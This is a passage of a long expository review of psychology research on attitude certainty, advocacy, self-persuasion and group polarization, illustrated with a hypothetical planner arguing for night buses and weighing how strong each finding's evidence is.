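DeAngelis (2012), in *Attitude-Relevant Thought, Attitude Certainty, and Resistance to Persuasion*, argues that the evidence for certainty increasing resistance to persuasion is weaker than citations of it suggest. DeAngelis found only one published experiment that had raised or lowered certainty and then tested resistance. The experimenters told students that most or few of their fellow students shared their view. Those who believed they were in the majority changed their views less after reading an opposing message.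 But they may have dismissed the message as a minority opinion, so the result isn't clear evidence that certainty caused the resistance.

DeAngelis then ran a new experiment in which participants thought either about an issue or about something unrelated. A week later, some of them read a message that argued against their view. Thinking about the issue did not make participants detectably more certain, although an earlier study by Barden and Petty had found that more thought goes with more certainty. People who were more certain were somewhat less likely to change their attitude at all, but certainty did not affect how far attitudes moved after the message. Because the thinking task failed to raise certainty, the experiment couldn't properly test the effects of raising it. The results do suggest that giving people a chance to think won't reliably make them more certain.

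Certainty may protect some views more than others, depending on what the view consists of. Mara is at +1 because she sees strong reasons for night buses and one strong reason against. Suppose a colleague, Petra, is also at +1 because she sees a few mild advantages and no drawbacks. Psychologists call Mara's attitude ambivalent and Petra's univalent, or one-sided.

In *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty* (2008), Clarkson and Tormala, with Derek Rucker, found in three experiments that raising certainty made one-sided attitudes more resistant to persuasion and ambivalent attitudes less resistant. They call this amplification, meaning that certainty strengthens whatever effect an attitude already tends to have. Petra's attitude tends to resist persuasion, and it resists more when she becomes surer. Mara becomes easier to persuade as she grows surer, because she already accepts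 part of the other side's case. If she is certain that the drivers are overstretched, a memo on the subject will affect her more than if she only suspects it.

The toy calculation misses this because it treats a +1 built from opposing thoughts as being as solid as a +1 built from mild agreement, provided both have the same weight behind them. If amplification is right, Mara's six mixed thoughts could leave her more open to the memo than the calculation suggests. Her speech might then make her easier to persuade, if she comes away trusting both the advantages and the problem with the drivers. But if writing only about the advantages stops her thinking about the drivers, she might become harder to persuade, more like Petra.

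This may help explain why studies of certainty have reached different results. In *The Interactive Effects of Ambivalence and Certainty on Political Opinion Stability*, Luttrell, Petty and Briñol note that both certainty and ambivalence have a mixed record of predicting whether political opinions stay the same over time. If certainty makes some attitudes more stable and others less stable, a study that averages over everybody could easily find no effect.

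### Do surer people argue more, and does arguing make them surer still?

These findings form a loop only if greater certainty makes Mara argue more often and arguing more often makes her surer.

People who are more certain of an attitude are generally more willing to try to persuade others, but this depends on the kind of certainty. A person can be sure what their attitude is (clarity) or sure that it is the right one to have (correctness). Cheatham and Tormala (2015), in *Attitude Certainty and Attitudinal Advocacy*, found in four studies that correctness, not clarity, made people intend to persuade others. An earlier study by Petrocelli, Tormala and Rucker had found that repeatedly expressing an attitude increases clarity. If Mara says all week that she likes night buses, she may become very clear about her opinion without becoming more inclined to persuade anyone else.

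People who believe that attitudes rarely change are more certain of their own, which makes them more willing to advocate. But they also expect other people's attitudes to stay the same, which makes them less willing to advocate. *Belief in the immutability of attitudes both increases and decreases advocacy* (2016) reports both effects occurring at the same time across five studies.

The clearest challenge to the loop comes from *When in Doubt, Shout!* (2010). In it, David Gal and Derek Rucker investigated an observation from Leon Festinger's case study of a religious group, whose members tried harder to win converts after events had contradicted their beliefs. They shook people's confidence in beliefs those people cared about, then measured how much they advocated them. Across three experiments, people with shaken confidence advocated more than people whose confidence was intact.

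According to Christianity Today (2011), students in one experiment wrote down their views on animal testing, half of them with the hand they don't normally use, because earlier studies had found that people have less confidence in what they write that way. Everyone then wrote something persuasive with their usual hand, and the students who had used the other hand first wrote significantly more words. Doubt could explain this, though they could also have been making up for what they had left unsaid when writing was difficult. Doubt fits the other results better, because the effect was weaker when people had affirmed their beliefs, and it depended on how important the belief was and how open-minded the audience seemed.

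So people who argue more for a view aren't always more certain of it. If Mara starts defending night buses at lunch, she may have become convinced, or she may have just read the union's memo and be trying to reassure herself.

Cheatham's (2017) Stanford dissertation found a curved relationship between certainty and advocacy. Very certain people advocate most, moderately certain people least, and very uncertain people somewhat more than the moderately certain. This curve can reconcile the two sets of findings. A study that compares moderate with high certainty will find that certainty increases advocacy, while one that pushes people from moderate certainty into doubt may find that doubt increases it.

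If advocacy does restore a doubter's confidence, the shape of this curve suggests that the loop would run mainly among people who are already very sure. Mara would argue her way from serious doubt to moderate certainty, where people argue least, and the process would slow down. Tom starts near the top of the curve, so if arguing makes him surer, he will argue more. But the curve comes from comparing different people at different levels of certainty. To see whether anyone moves along it in this way, researchers would have to follow the same people through several rounds of advocacy.

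Advocacy doesn't make everyone surer, which is reason to doubt the other half of the loop too. *Meta-Cognition Predicts Attitude Depolarization and Intentions to Engage With the Opposition* reports two studies of people who argued for their own opinions. In one, with 276 participants, those who felt little confidence in their advocacy tended to become more moderate. If Mara's speech goes badly, and she can tell, she may end up less keen on night buses than she was before it. In the other study, with 495 participants, people's confidence in their advocacy predicted whether they intended to engage with people who disagreed with them, whatever their audience's views. A confident Mara might therefore be the first to talk to the drivers' union, where she would hear the best arguments against her plan.

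## Does it matter that colleagues agree and are listening?

Before Mara faces the council or the drivers' union, she will probably try out her speech on her own team, most of whom also want the night service. People at work often argue in front of colleagues who already agree with them. Mara's colleagues may give her reasons she hadn't thought of, or repeat her own back to her. Once they have heard her take a position, she may find it harder to abandon. Their agreement may affect her even if they say nothing.

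### Speaking for the majority

Gordijn, Postmes and de Vries tested this last possibility in *Devil's advocate or advocate of oneself*. In two studies, people argued either for or against their own side, on behalf of either a majority or a minority. Those who argued for their own side persuaded themselves more when they spoke for a majority, while those who argued against it persuaded themselves more when they spoke for a minority.

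The number and kind of arguments people gave didn't differ when they had a crowd behind them, so a reader couldn't have told from Mara's speech how far it would change her. The result seemed to depend on how similar people felt to the group they were arguing for. This fits an earlier finding in *Convergent and divergent processing of majority and minority arguments* (de Dreu, de Vries and colleagues, 1999) that people who receive arguments identify more with a majority than with a minority.

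Persuasion could also make people feel more similar to a group, since someone who has just talked herself into supporting night buses may feel closer to the people who want them. Gordijn and her colleagues therefore ran two more studies in which they varied the similarity themselves. People who argued for a group they belonged to were persuaded more when it was a majority. People who argued for a group they didn't belong to were persuaded more when it was a minority, because a minority seemed less threatening.

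Mara's rehearsal combines the conditions that favoured self-persuasion, because she is arguing for her own view, among her own colleagues, and most of them agree with her. If most people at her company opposed night buses, she could give the same speech for the few who wanted them, but these results suggest that it would have less effect on her own view. Briñol and his colleagues explained the effect of an audience by how hard people work to convince it. But extra effort should change the arguments, so it doesn't easily explain why the same speech would have a different effect.

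### Why do like-minded groups become more extreme?

When the rehearsal turns into a discussion, it may lead to group polarization, in which people who lean the same way lean further that way after talking about an issue.

James Stoner, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, discovered the effect in 1961 while studying risk. People advised imaginary characters on how much risk to take, first alone and then in a group. One character was a chess player who could try a risky manoeuvre against a much stronger opponent. According to Simply Psychology's *Group Polarization*, people on their own recommended it if the chance of success was at least 30%, but after discussion 10% was enough. Other dilemmas made groups more cautious. Most people advised a father with no savings against betting on a stock tip, and discussion made them more opposed.

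In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni showed that the effect extends beyond risk. They had about 140 French schoolboys discuss General de Gaulle, whom they liked, and Americans, whom they didn't. Afterwards the boys thought better of de Gaulle and worse of Americans. More than 200 studies have since found that discussion polarizes attitudes when everybody starts on the same side, according to *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions* (Brauer, Judd and Gliner, 1995). Most of the classic experiments used strangers and invented dilemmas, but *Making better decisions in groups* reports similar shifts among jurors and panels of judges.

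Psychologists usually explain the effect in one of two ways. According to persuasive arguments theory, people learn new reasons from each other. Suppose Mara and two colleagues each know two advantages of night buses, worth +3 each, and one objection, worth −3. Each takes the average, so all three start at (3 + 3 − 3) / 3 = +1. If they then tell each other everything, their new averages depend on which of these reasons the others already knew.

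| What the three colleagues know | Each alone | After sharing everything |
|---|---|---|
| Different advantages, same objection | +1 | +2.1 |
| Same advantages, same objection | +1 | +1 |
| Same advantages, different objections | +1 | −0.6 |

In the first row, the three colleagues end up with six advantages and one objection, so they all become much keener on the plan without anyone giving in to pressure. In the last row, they discover that each had a different worry, and they all turn against the plan. According to the theory, the last row is uncommon because people mostly voice arguments that support the view they arrived with. If the colleagues keep their worries to themselves, they all stay at +1, and none of them learns that the plan has three problems.

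The other explanation is social comparison. Many people like to see themselves as a little more committed than average to whatever their group values. The psychologist Roger Brown described this as being "different from the mean—in the right direction and to the right degree". If Mara learns that her colleagues are as keen on night buses as she is, she has to become keener to be ahead of them. Her colleagues do the same, so the average rises.

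Experiments that isolate one part of a discussion support both explanations. People polarize when they read other people's arguments without learning what those people concluded, as persuasive arguments theory predicts. They also polarize when they see only other people's ratings, as social comparison theory predicts. In Daniel Isenberg's 1986 meta-analysis, the average correlation with polarization was about 0.75 for persuasive arguments and about 0.44 for social comparison, so both seem to matter, and arguments seem to matter more. But these correlations don't show how much of the effect each explanation accounts for, because they come from different experiments, and an experimenter who hands out ten good arguments will probably find a larger effect than one who hands out two.

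Groups that start out divided are a better test, because the two theories make opposite predictions about them. If half the group favours a plan and half opposes it, social comparison predicts that the gap will widen, because people try to outdo others on their own side. Persuasive arguments theory predicts that it will shrink, because each half hears reasons it didn't know. In two experiments with 455 undergraduates, *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* found that the gap shrank dramatically. It also found ordinary group polarization, but the effect was small in comparison. An hour with the drivers' union might therefore change Mara's view more than an hour with her own team.

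Neither theory explains everything. In *Frame-Induced Group Polarization in Small Discussion Networks* (2017), small groups whose members had picked the same team discussed how much to bet on it. Groups backing the favourite shifted more than groups backing the underdog, although both should have had new arguments to share. Groups whose members initially disagreed more about the bet also shifted more. But in the first row of the table, the three colleagues start in perfect agreement and still move a long way. *Opinion Network Modeling and Experiment* (2020) objects more generally that both theories predict a like-minded group will polarize on any matter of judgement, however its members' opinions are spread out. *Meta-analysis*, a 2024 article on research methods, still uses the choice between the two theories as its example of an unanswered question.

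### Is it what you hear or what you say?

Both theories are about what people learn from others. But people in a discussion also talk, and Downing, Judd and Brauer had already found that people can become more extreme just by stating a view repeatedly. In an ordinary meeting, people hear most about the same issues they talk about most, so it is hard to tell whether the talking or the hearing affects them.

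Brauer and colleagues used a schedule to separate the effect of stating a view from the effect of hearing others state theirs. They sorted 140 students at the University of Colorado into groups of four who leaned the same way on five political issues, such as military spending. They added a sixth issue on which the group disagreed, because students in a pilot study had noticed that they agreed about everything and stopped taking the experiment seriously. The students then met in pairs, 15 times each. One student spoke for 30 seconds about the issue on a slip of paper while the other listened in silence, and then they swapped. Each student stated their view on an issue between zero and six times and heard somebody else's between zero and five times. The schedule made these two numbers almost independent.

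At the end, the students rated the issues on a 29-point scale, as in the earlier studies of repetition. Each additional time a student had stated a view, it ended up 0.09 points more extreme on average. Hearing one more statement added 0.05 points, which was not statistically significant. Hearing one more person added 0.21 points, a larger effect but just short of significance (p = .051). If this effect is real, three colleagues who each praise night buses once will affect Mara more than one colleague who praises them three times.

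Speaking polarized some groups much more than others. To find out why, Brauer and colleagues transcribed recordings from 16 groups, half where speaking had the largest effect and half where it had the smallest. They counted how often people stated a position, repeated their own arguments or used someone else's argument.

| What the group did more of | Correlation with how much speaking polarized it |
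|---|---|
| Stated positions | −0.07 |
| Repeated their own arguments | 0.35 (not significant) |
| Used each other's arguments | 0.62 |

The correlation was still 0.54 after Brauer and colleagues controlled for the quality of the arguments, which might have been higher in groups that used each other's arguments. With only 16 groups, chosen from the two extremes, these correlations are imprecise and probably too high. They are a reason to run an experiment, which Brauer and colleagues did.

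This time 46 groups of three talked freely for 16 minutes. Two members of each group had secret instructions to keep bringing up certain issues. In half the groups, the third member had secret instructions to reuse the others' arguments, with phrases like "As Jennifer pointed out earlier". In the other half, the third member had to avoid those arguments and not even say "Good point!"

On average, views moved further from the middle, from 8.36 to 8.85 points away. Each additional statement of a view went with a position 0.29 points more extreme, three times the increase in the first study. Once again, hearing others had no detectable effect. The increase per statement was 0.44 points when the third member reused arguments, and 0.14 points, not significantly different from zero, when the third member avoided them.

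This is decent but inconclusive evidence that being echoed matters. The difference between 0.44 and 0.14 was only marginally significant (p < .10), and became significant when Brauer and colleagues left out one unusual group, whose members said at least 30 times that they knew nothing about the issue. Groups with an echoing member also didn't become reliably more extreme overall than the other groups. The instructions may have been too weak to show a larger difference, since groups told not to reuse arguments still did so about six times, compared with 11 times in the others. Students also now chose how often to speak, so some may have spoken more because their views were already hardening.

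Brauer and colleagues suggest three reasons why an echo might harden a view. Hearing someone else repeat your argument could make it easier to remember. You could feel responsible for the argument once others rely on it. Or you could take the repetition as a sign that the argument is good, which they consider most likely. If so, an echo raises thought confidence. Quillette's *Conformity and the Dangers of Group Polarization* (2019) lists a similar effect, corroboration, as a cause of group polarization, along with information and social comparison. If Ines tells the team, "As Mara said, the nurses need this", Mara may give her own argument more weight even though she has learned nothing new about nurses.

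Talking with like-minded people doesn't always harden views, though. In two groups, neutral members took the opposite side after hearing the others argue strongly. Brauer and colleagues excluded those groups because group polarization requires people to start on the same side. That was reasonable, but a real team can't drop its neutral members, and some of them may react to Mara's enthusiasm by looking for problems.

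### Does saying it in public make a view harder to change?

After the rehearsal, everyone on the team knows where Mara stands. If she changed her mind, she would have to explain herself, which she wouldn't have to do if she had written the speech and shown it to no one.

Kiesler and Sakumura had every student go on record, so their experiment couldn't show what going on record adds. Gopinath and Nyer (2009) studied public commitment directly in two experiments, reported in *The effect of public commitment on resistance to persuasion*. They found that attitude certainty and the importance of the issue help explain why a public commitment makes people resist opposing messages. Mara might leave the meeting surer of her view and more convinced that the night service matters, and for both reasons be less swayed by the union's memo.

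The effect also depended on how susceptible people were to social pressure and how close the source of the opposing message was to them. Gopinath and Nyer also examined preference for consistency, but they don't report confirming its influence. These results suggest that people stand by a public statement partly because of what others will think of them, and that wanting to agree with their own past words may matter less.

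If it matters that colleagues are listening, some of the resistance may be a performance. Mara could have private doubts about night buses and still defend them in front of her team. To find out, researchers would have to compare what people say in front of their colleagues with what they answer anonymously. But Simply Psychology reports that in an early study of risk, people's private judgements also became riskier after a group discussion, and the change was still detectable weeks later.

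### How much of the group effect is your own doing?

The studies by Brauer and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much speaking and hearing others each contributed to more extreme views. In the first study, after adjusting for students' initial ratings, views on discussed issues were 0.97 points more extreme than views on undiscussed ones. Students stated a view on each issue 2.6 times on average, with each time adding 0.09 points, so speaking contributed about 0.23 points, or a quarter of the difference. They heard from an average of 1.4 different people on each issue, with each person adding 0.21 points, so hearing others contributed about 0.29 points, or just under a third.

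| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Polarization to explain | 0.97 points | 0.49 points |
| From stating one's own view | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| From hearing others | 0.29 | −0.25 (not significantly different from 0) |

In the second study, the same calculation attributes more than the whole rise to people's own statements. That is possible if their views would otherwise have drifted back towards the middle, but it mainly shows how rough the method is. Even in the first study, the margin of error runs from about 0.05 to 0.42 points for speaking and from roughly zero to 0.6 for hearing others. The second study also couldn't measure the effect of hearing from more people, because almost everyone in each group talked about every issue.

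The first study also leaves almost half the difference unexplained. Some of it may come from the choice of issues, since students discussed only those their group already leaned the same way on. The experimenters didn't let listeners reply, so nobody could answer a point or agree with it on the spot.

So the best estimate is that a person's own arguments account for at least a quarter of the polarization in these groups, and possibly most of it. The experiments on persuasive arguments show that other people's arguments matter too. The two influences can't be separated completely, because the effect of speaking seems to depend on how others respond. If Mara makes her case to a team that listens politely and moves on to the next item, she may leave with much the same view. She is more likely to harden it if her colleagues spend the rest of the meeting quoting her.

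## When does making your own case leave a view unchanged or soften it?

Some people make their case and end up where they started, or closer to neutral. As noted earlier, people who had to keep thinking after their ideas ran out polarized less, and people who felt they had argued badly tended to become more moderate.

We can use the toy calculation to look for other examples. Anything that brings opposing points to mind should soften Mara's view, and anything that makes her distrust her own thoughts should leave it roughly unchanged.

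### When your own values conflict

In 1991 Akiva Liberman and Shelly Chaiken found that thinking about an issue moderates people's views when their values conflict on it. Mara thinks a city should treat its low-paid workers decently, which counts in favour of night buses because many of those workers finish late. She also thinks an employer should look after its staff, which counts against night buses because the drivers would have to work at night. When she thinks of a cleaner stranded at the station, she soon thinks of the driver too. If she has eight thoughts, four in favour and four against, the calculation moves her view from +1 to +0.2. With sixteen thoughts, evenly split, it moves her view to +0.11. More thinking makes her view milder, whereas Tesser and Conlee found that it made people's views more extreme.

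This only works if people average their thoughts. If they add them up, four points in favour and four against cancel out, and Mara stays at +1. Averaging therefore explains Liberman and Chaiken's result a little more easily. But people with conflicting values may already have counted the advantages in their first rating and then come up mostly with objections, in which case adding would also soften their view.

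Views can become milder without any clash of values when people consider more aspects of a thing. *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment by Patricia Linville in which people rated a chocolate-chip cookie on either two features or six, such as chewiness and butteriness. Those who rated six judged the cookie less extremely. A 2024 review, *Intraindividual Conflicts Reduce the Polarization of Attitudes*, extends the idea to conflicts within a person more generally, but notes that hardly any research has explicitly tried to make extreme views milder.

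Conflicting values may not moderate people who argue for one side. If Mara leaves the drivers out of her speech and so never thinks about them, only the four favourable thoughts remain, and the calculation gives +2.3 instead of the +0.2 she reaches when she thinks freely. To test this, researchers would have to find people with conflicting values and randomly assign some of them to argue for one side.

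### When feelings and beliefs disagree

In Chaiken and Yates's experiment, writing essays made people's views more extreme only when their feelings about the issue matched their beliefs about it.

Suppose Mara's colleague Karim has loved night buses since he was a student but believes that this one will lose money. When he writes in favour of it, the facts he knows best are about losses. Thinking harder brings up more of those facts, which give his enthusiasm little support. Someone who likes the plan and also believes it will pay for itself is likely to find that each new thought fits the others.

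Chaiken and Yates studied people whose feelings and beliefs already matched, rather than making them match. Such people have probably thought more about the issue and may care more about it, and either could be the real reason they polarized. Karim's view may not be secure even if it doesn't polarize. When feelings and beliefs don't match, attitudes tend to be less stable and to give way more easily, so someone else's argument may still push him one way or the other.

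### Asking yourself why you feel as you do

In the mere thought experiments, people could think about a subject however they liked, whereas Timothy Wilson and his colleagues asked people to work out why they felt the way they did. In one of their experiments, published in 1993, students chose a poster to take home. Those who first analysed their reasons for liking or disliking the posters tended to choose different ones from students who hadn't, and were less satisfied with their choice a few weeks later.

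Wilson's explanation is that people often don't know where their feelings come from. When asked for reasons, they give ones that are easy to put into words, then adopt the view those reasons imply. Perhaps Mara likes night buses mostly because she likes the idea of a city that is awake at two in the morning. That is awkward to write in a report, so she writes that the buses would cut the hospital's taxi bill. This reason is sensible but dull, and her rating may fall to match it. If the easy reasons had been better than her real ones, her rating could have risen instead. On this account, analysing reasons can soften a view or strengthen it, depending on which reasons are easy to state.

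*Message-induced polarization and depolarization* reports an online experiment in which 204 people thought freely about alcohol or non-organic food, analysed the reasons for their attitude to it, or did something distracting. On measures that combined several questions, thinking freely made attitudes slightly more extreme and analysing reasons made them slightly more moderate, as the theory predicts.

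The results were quite different when a single question measured the attitude. Both tasks polarized women who had not done an exercise meant to activate their knowledge of the subject, and moderated women who had. Neither task had much effect on men. The dissertation leaves open whether this pattern is real or an accident of sampling or measurement. With at most about 25 people in each condition, an accident seems quite likely. Several questions usually measure an attitude more reliably than one, so the small predicted effects are stronger evidence than this odd pattern, though still weak.

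### When you doubt where the facts came from

Mara's passenger forecast might come from the transport ministry or from the company that sells the buses, and how credible she finds the source could determine whether thinking hardens or softens her view. In the first experiment in *The Effect of Message Credibility, Need for Cognitive Closure, and Information Sufficiency*, Pfeiffer, Deval and Silvera (2019) found that thinking polarized people's attitudes when the source of a message was credible and moderated them when it was less credible. They point out that earlier research had mostly found conditions that weaken the effect of thinking, and few that reverse it.

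Distrusting her new thoughts can only stop Mara's view from moving. Her view can soften if the doubt also makes her think of objections ("of course the manufacturer expects full buses"), or if it weakens the starting view itself because that view rested on the forecast. The view of someone who held it before seeing any forecast would depend less on the forecast, so this finding probably applies best to opinions that people have only recently taken from a message.

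In two further experiments, Pfeiffer and colleagues showed that the effect of thinking also depends on need for cognitive closure, or how much a person wants a definite answer. The second experiment added another influence, information sufficiency, meaning whether people have enough information for their purposes.

### Does explaining how a policy works moderate people?

People tend to think they understand everyday objects, such as toilets and combination locks, better than they do, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. When they have to explain step by step how an object works, they notice gaps in their knowledge and rate their understanding lower. Fernbach and colleagues suspected that many extreme political opinions rest on the same illusion. If so, people who try to explain how a policy works should notice how little they know and become more moderate.

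Listing reasons for a policy is different from explaining how it would work. Mara can say that night buses are fair to nurses without knowing anything about rosters, but to explain how a night service would get nurses home, she has to say who will drive, when those drivers will sleep and what happens to the morning timetable.

In the first experiment, 198 Americans rated how well they understood six policies, including a flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. Each then explained how two of the policies work. Their average rating of their own understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale. Among the 87 who had stated their position beforehand, the average distance from neutral fell from 1.41 to 1.28, out of a maximum of 3. That is about the same change as if one rating in eight had moved one point towards neutral and the rest had not changed.

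Some of these people may have felt obliged to sound more modest after a poor explanation. The experimenters therefore had another 111 people state their position only after explaining. Their average distance from neutral was 1.19, which was also lower than 1.41, though the difference was only just statistically significant. People who were less certain of their position after explaining tended to hold much more moderate ones (a correlation of −0.75 between uncertainty and extremity). But the experimenters asked about certainty only at the end, so they could not show that explaining had reduced it.

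In the second experiment, 47 of the 112 people analyzed explained how policies work, and the other 65 listed reasons for their position. Explaining made positions more moderate, while listing reasons left them unchanged on average. Based on the published test statistic, the difference between the groups was almost exactly at the usual threshold of significance, so the evidence for it was weak even before anyone tried to repeat the experiment.

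People who gave a reason that only evaluated the policy became more extreme, while other kinds of reasons had no effect. An evaluation such as "it's a terrible idea" only repeats the person's opinion, so the result fits Downing and colleagues' findings on repetition.

In the third experiment, 92 people either explained a policy or listed reasons for their view of it, and could then donate a 20-cent bonus to a group campaigning on the issue. Among people with the strongest initial views, those who had listed reasons were more likely to donate than those who had explained the policy. Fernbach and colleagues took this to mean that explaining had softened people's views. But everyone did one task or the other, so the difference may have arisen because listing reasons hardened them.

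Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, repeated the original study's second experiment twice, with 306 and 405 people, and its third once, with 343. They published their plans in advance. As in the original, explaining policies lowered people's ratings of their own understanding, but it did not make their positions more moderate or reduce favouritism towards their own party. None of the key effects was statistically significant. Crawford and Ruscio also checked whether the effects were so small that the original study could hardly have detected them, and only one passed that test.

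*Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, also lists a failed replication by Walker and colleagues from 2023. Since the replications were much larger than the original study, the best estimate is that explaining a policy makes little or no difference to how extreme people's opinions are. Explaining does seem to lower people's sense of how well they understand the policy, so they can discover that they don't know how it works and still favour it as much as before.

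To find where the moderating effect still holds, researchers later tested other policies. *Too humble for words* gives examples such as cancelling student debt, capping the price of medicines and tightening background checks on gun buyers. In these experiments, explaining moderated people only on issues they judged by their consequences, and not on issues where they held protected values, which they refuse to trade against anything else. People presumably judge a bus timetable by its consequences, so explaining might moderate Mara. But a flat tax and cap-and-trade also look like issues people judge by their consequences, so the distinction doesn't easily explain why the close replications failed.

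*Extremism, knowledge, and overconfidence in the covid-19 restriction times* found that the more people's ratings of their own understanding fell after an explanation task, the more moderate their attitudes became. This held for both supporters and opponents of self-restraint during the pandemic. But the result is a correlation between two changes, and someone who feels more cautious when filling in the second questionnaire will rate their understanding lower and their attitude less extreme, whatever they learned from explaining.

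Crawford and Ruscio also found that people who gave justifications for their beliefs came to hold them more strongly, which Fernbach and colleagues had not found on average. The design Crawford and Ruscio copied has no group that does neither task, so the size of this effect is hard to judge. The effect might partly come from stating the same position twice.

### A large survey with a proper control group

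Most of the experiments on advocacy lacked a control group that made no argument. The political scientist Blumenau (2025) included one in *Does Reason-Giving Affect Political Attitudes?* and used a much larger sample. In January 2022, 3,010 people in the UK gave their positions on four of six political issues, such as the minimum wage, the top rate of income tax and transgender rights. Half of them, chosen at random, first had to list as many reasons as they could for their view. In May and June, 2,545 of the same people answered again under the same instructions, and 1,438 new people joined.

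Blumenau asked whether giving reasons improves the quality of opinions, and he set out two rival accounts. In one, people form an opinion by averaging the considerations that happen to come to mind. Writing down reasons brings up more considerations, so answers should become less erratic and people should disagree less. In the other, people react instantly and then look for reasons to justify their reaction. If so, writing down reasons should leave opinions unchanged or make them more extreme.

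He measured polarization as the average distance between each answer and the group's average answer. This reflects disagreement between people rather than change within one person, but if many people became more extreme, disagreement should widen too, at least on issues that divide people.

Giving reasons did not detectably harden people's views. It changed the average distance between their answers by 0.000 in the first round (confidence interval −0.029 to 0.033), on questions with five possible answers. The change was 0.016 in the second round and 0.024 among the new participants, and neither was distinguishable from zero. When everybody leans the same way on an issue, they could all harden without disagreeing more, but the average position didn't shift detectably either. Giving reasons also didn't make people's answers more consistent between the two rounds.

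People in the reasons group took the task seriously. They typically spent 69 seconds on each issue before answering, compared with 6 seconds in the control group, and wrote between 15 and 22 words. Still, this is much less than a speech. Participants were also explaining themselves to a survey company, with nobody to persuade, and Briñol and colleagues' studies suggest that this would weaken any self-persuasion. Other research suggests that people reason with more bias when they are in an argumentative frame of mind, which a polite survey question may not produce.

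The average could also have stayed the same because some people hardened and equally many softened. Blumenau found little sign of differences by age, education, political attention or past vote, but he did not have the same people rate their opinions before and after giving reasons in the same session. He also did not measure how strongly people held their opinions. He calls this an important omission, because people who look for reasons to justify a reaction might grow more confident in it without changing their position. His experiment is strong evidence that a minute of writing reasons doesn't generally make political opinions more extreme, but it did not test whether people became more certain or more resistant to changing their minds.

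### How common is polarization in the first place?

Even in experiments that found polarization, many people's views did not become more extreme. Almost half of the ratings in Tesser and Cowan's thinking group stayed the same or became milder. Miller and colleagues' participants reported that their views on capital punishment had become more extreme, but their ratings did not show this.

Polarization looks rarer still when researchers track how each person's attitude changes. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* revisited a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, which researchers often cite as proof that mixed evidence drives people apart. The study found that polarization was infrequent, and it offers evidence that attitudes in such experiments change simply because people engage with the topic. If so, the evidence matters less than the time people spend thinking about the topic, which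 makes this research more relevant to Mara than it first appears.

Most of the evidence that polarization is rare comes from people who received arguments or information. Velez and Liu write in *Confronting Core Issues* that recent studies rarely observe it, even when people meet opposing arguments on hot-button issues. They add that researchers know little about how people respond to arguments against their most deeply held attitudes, so they designed an experiment around each participant's own core issue. Someone like Tom, who has supported night buses for years, may respond differently from a survey participant who has only just started thinking about the subject.

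People can become more confident in an opinion without changing it. In an experiment on five less contentious issues, 3,001 people chose a side and then read reasons for it, reasons against it or both. Most kept their choice whichever reasons they read, and in many cases those who did became more confident that their side was better. However, they didn't write the reasons themselves, so the experiment didn't test self-persuasion.

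### What if your own side argues badly?

Suppose Karim speaks first at the council meeting and argues that night buses are good because buses are good. One might expect Mara to lose some enthusiasm after hearing such a poor case for her side. *Weak > Strong*, by Akhtar, Paunesku and Tormala, examines how weak arguments from one's own side affect people's willingness to advocate.

*How weak arguments can make a more effective call to arms* (Jarrett, 2013) describes four studies. In the first, 165 Americans read either weak or strong arguments by other voters for re-electing Barack Obama. Obama's supporters were more inclined to persuade others after reading the weak arguments, apparently because they felt more confident that they could make a better case. The arguments made no difference to his opponents' intentions.

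The effect depended on how people saw themselves. In another study, the researchers gave Obama supporters false feedback on a writing task, and weak arguments motivated only those who were told they were average debaters. The last two studies concerned a plan to make a school cafeteria entirely vegetarian. Weak arguments against the plan made opponents keener to join the campaign only if they were unsure of their attitude at first. Unsure opponents also tended to write longer messages of their own after reading weak arguments.

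This increase in advocacy doesn't show that weak arguments harden anybody's view. Akhtar and colleagues said explicitly that their research was not about attitude change and that weak arguments are not more persuasive than strong ones. A person may speak up because the case needs help and still be as unsure of it as before, like the doubters in Gal and Rucker's experiments. Mara might follow Karim's speech with a much longer one and still be at +1 when she starts. Giving the speech might then change her view, but Akhtar and colleagues didn't measure that effect.

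| Condition | What happens to the view | How strong is the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Values conflict on the issue | Thinking softens it | Moderate for thinking, untested for arguing one side |
| Feelings and beliefs disagree | Thinking and writing don't polarize it | Limited, because researchers didn't assign people to be inconsistent |
| People analyse why they feel as they do | It can move either way, with slight softening in one comparison | Weak, and the result changes with the scale |
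| The source of the information is doubtful | Thinking softens it | Limited, and mostly relevant to views taken from a message |
| People explain how a policy works | Felt understanding falls, but the view stays about as extreme | Strong, from three preregistered replications |
| People write brief reasons in a survey | No more disagreement between people on average, certainty not measured | Strong for extremity on familiar political issues |
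| People hear weak arguments from their own side | Unknown, but unsure supporters advocate more | Moderate for advocacy, none for attitudes |

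## Is it a mistake to grow surer after making your own case?

Mara's speech includes a forecast that the night service will carry at least 300 passengers a night. Before she started writing, she thought this was 60% likely. By the time she finishes, she would say 90%, although nobody has counted any passengers in the meantime. The forecast is a better test than her rating of +1 because it will turn out true or false, while a rating doesn't have to match any fact. The question is therefore whether the probability she gives the forecast should have risen.

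The argument that she has made a mistake is short:

1. Mara received no new facts while she was writing.
2. She looked for reasons on one side only.
3. Nobody should become surer by looking at one side of facts they already had.

It sounds convincing, but it depends on what counts as a new fact, and on whether Mara allows for the way she searched.

### Can you learn something without new facts?

Mara has known for years that the last bus leaves the hospital at 11:40 pm and that the late shift ends at midnight. While writing her speech, she puts the two together for the first time and realises that nobody on the late shift can get home by bus. A perfect reasoner would have seen this at once, along with every other consequence of what Mara knew, but real people have to work such things out and may not do so until they have a speech to write.

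Kelly (2008), in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, distinguishes two senses of evidence. In the narrow sense, evidence is data, such as crime statistics or passenger counts. In the broad sense, it is everything a person is aware of that affects what they are justified in believing, including the possible explanations they have thought of. Kelly's example is the idea that God designed living things to suit their surroundings. Darwin's theory offered another explanation of the same facts, so those facts supported design less than before, even for someone who saw no reason to prefer Darwin's explanation.

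Mara may be right to become surer, because she gained new evidence in the broad sense, though not in the narrow one. Only reasons she hadn't already taken into account can justify the increase. If the nurses were already part of why she said 60%, writing a paragraph about them gives her no grounds for going higher.

### What do five reasons show if you went looking for them?

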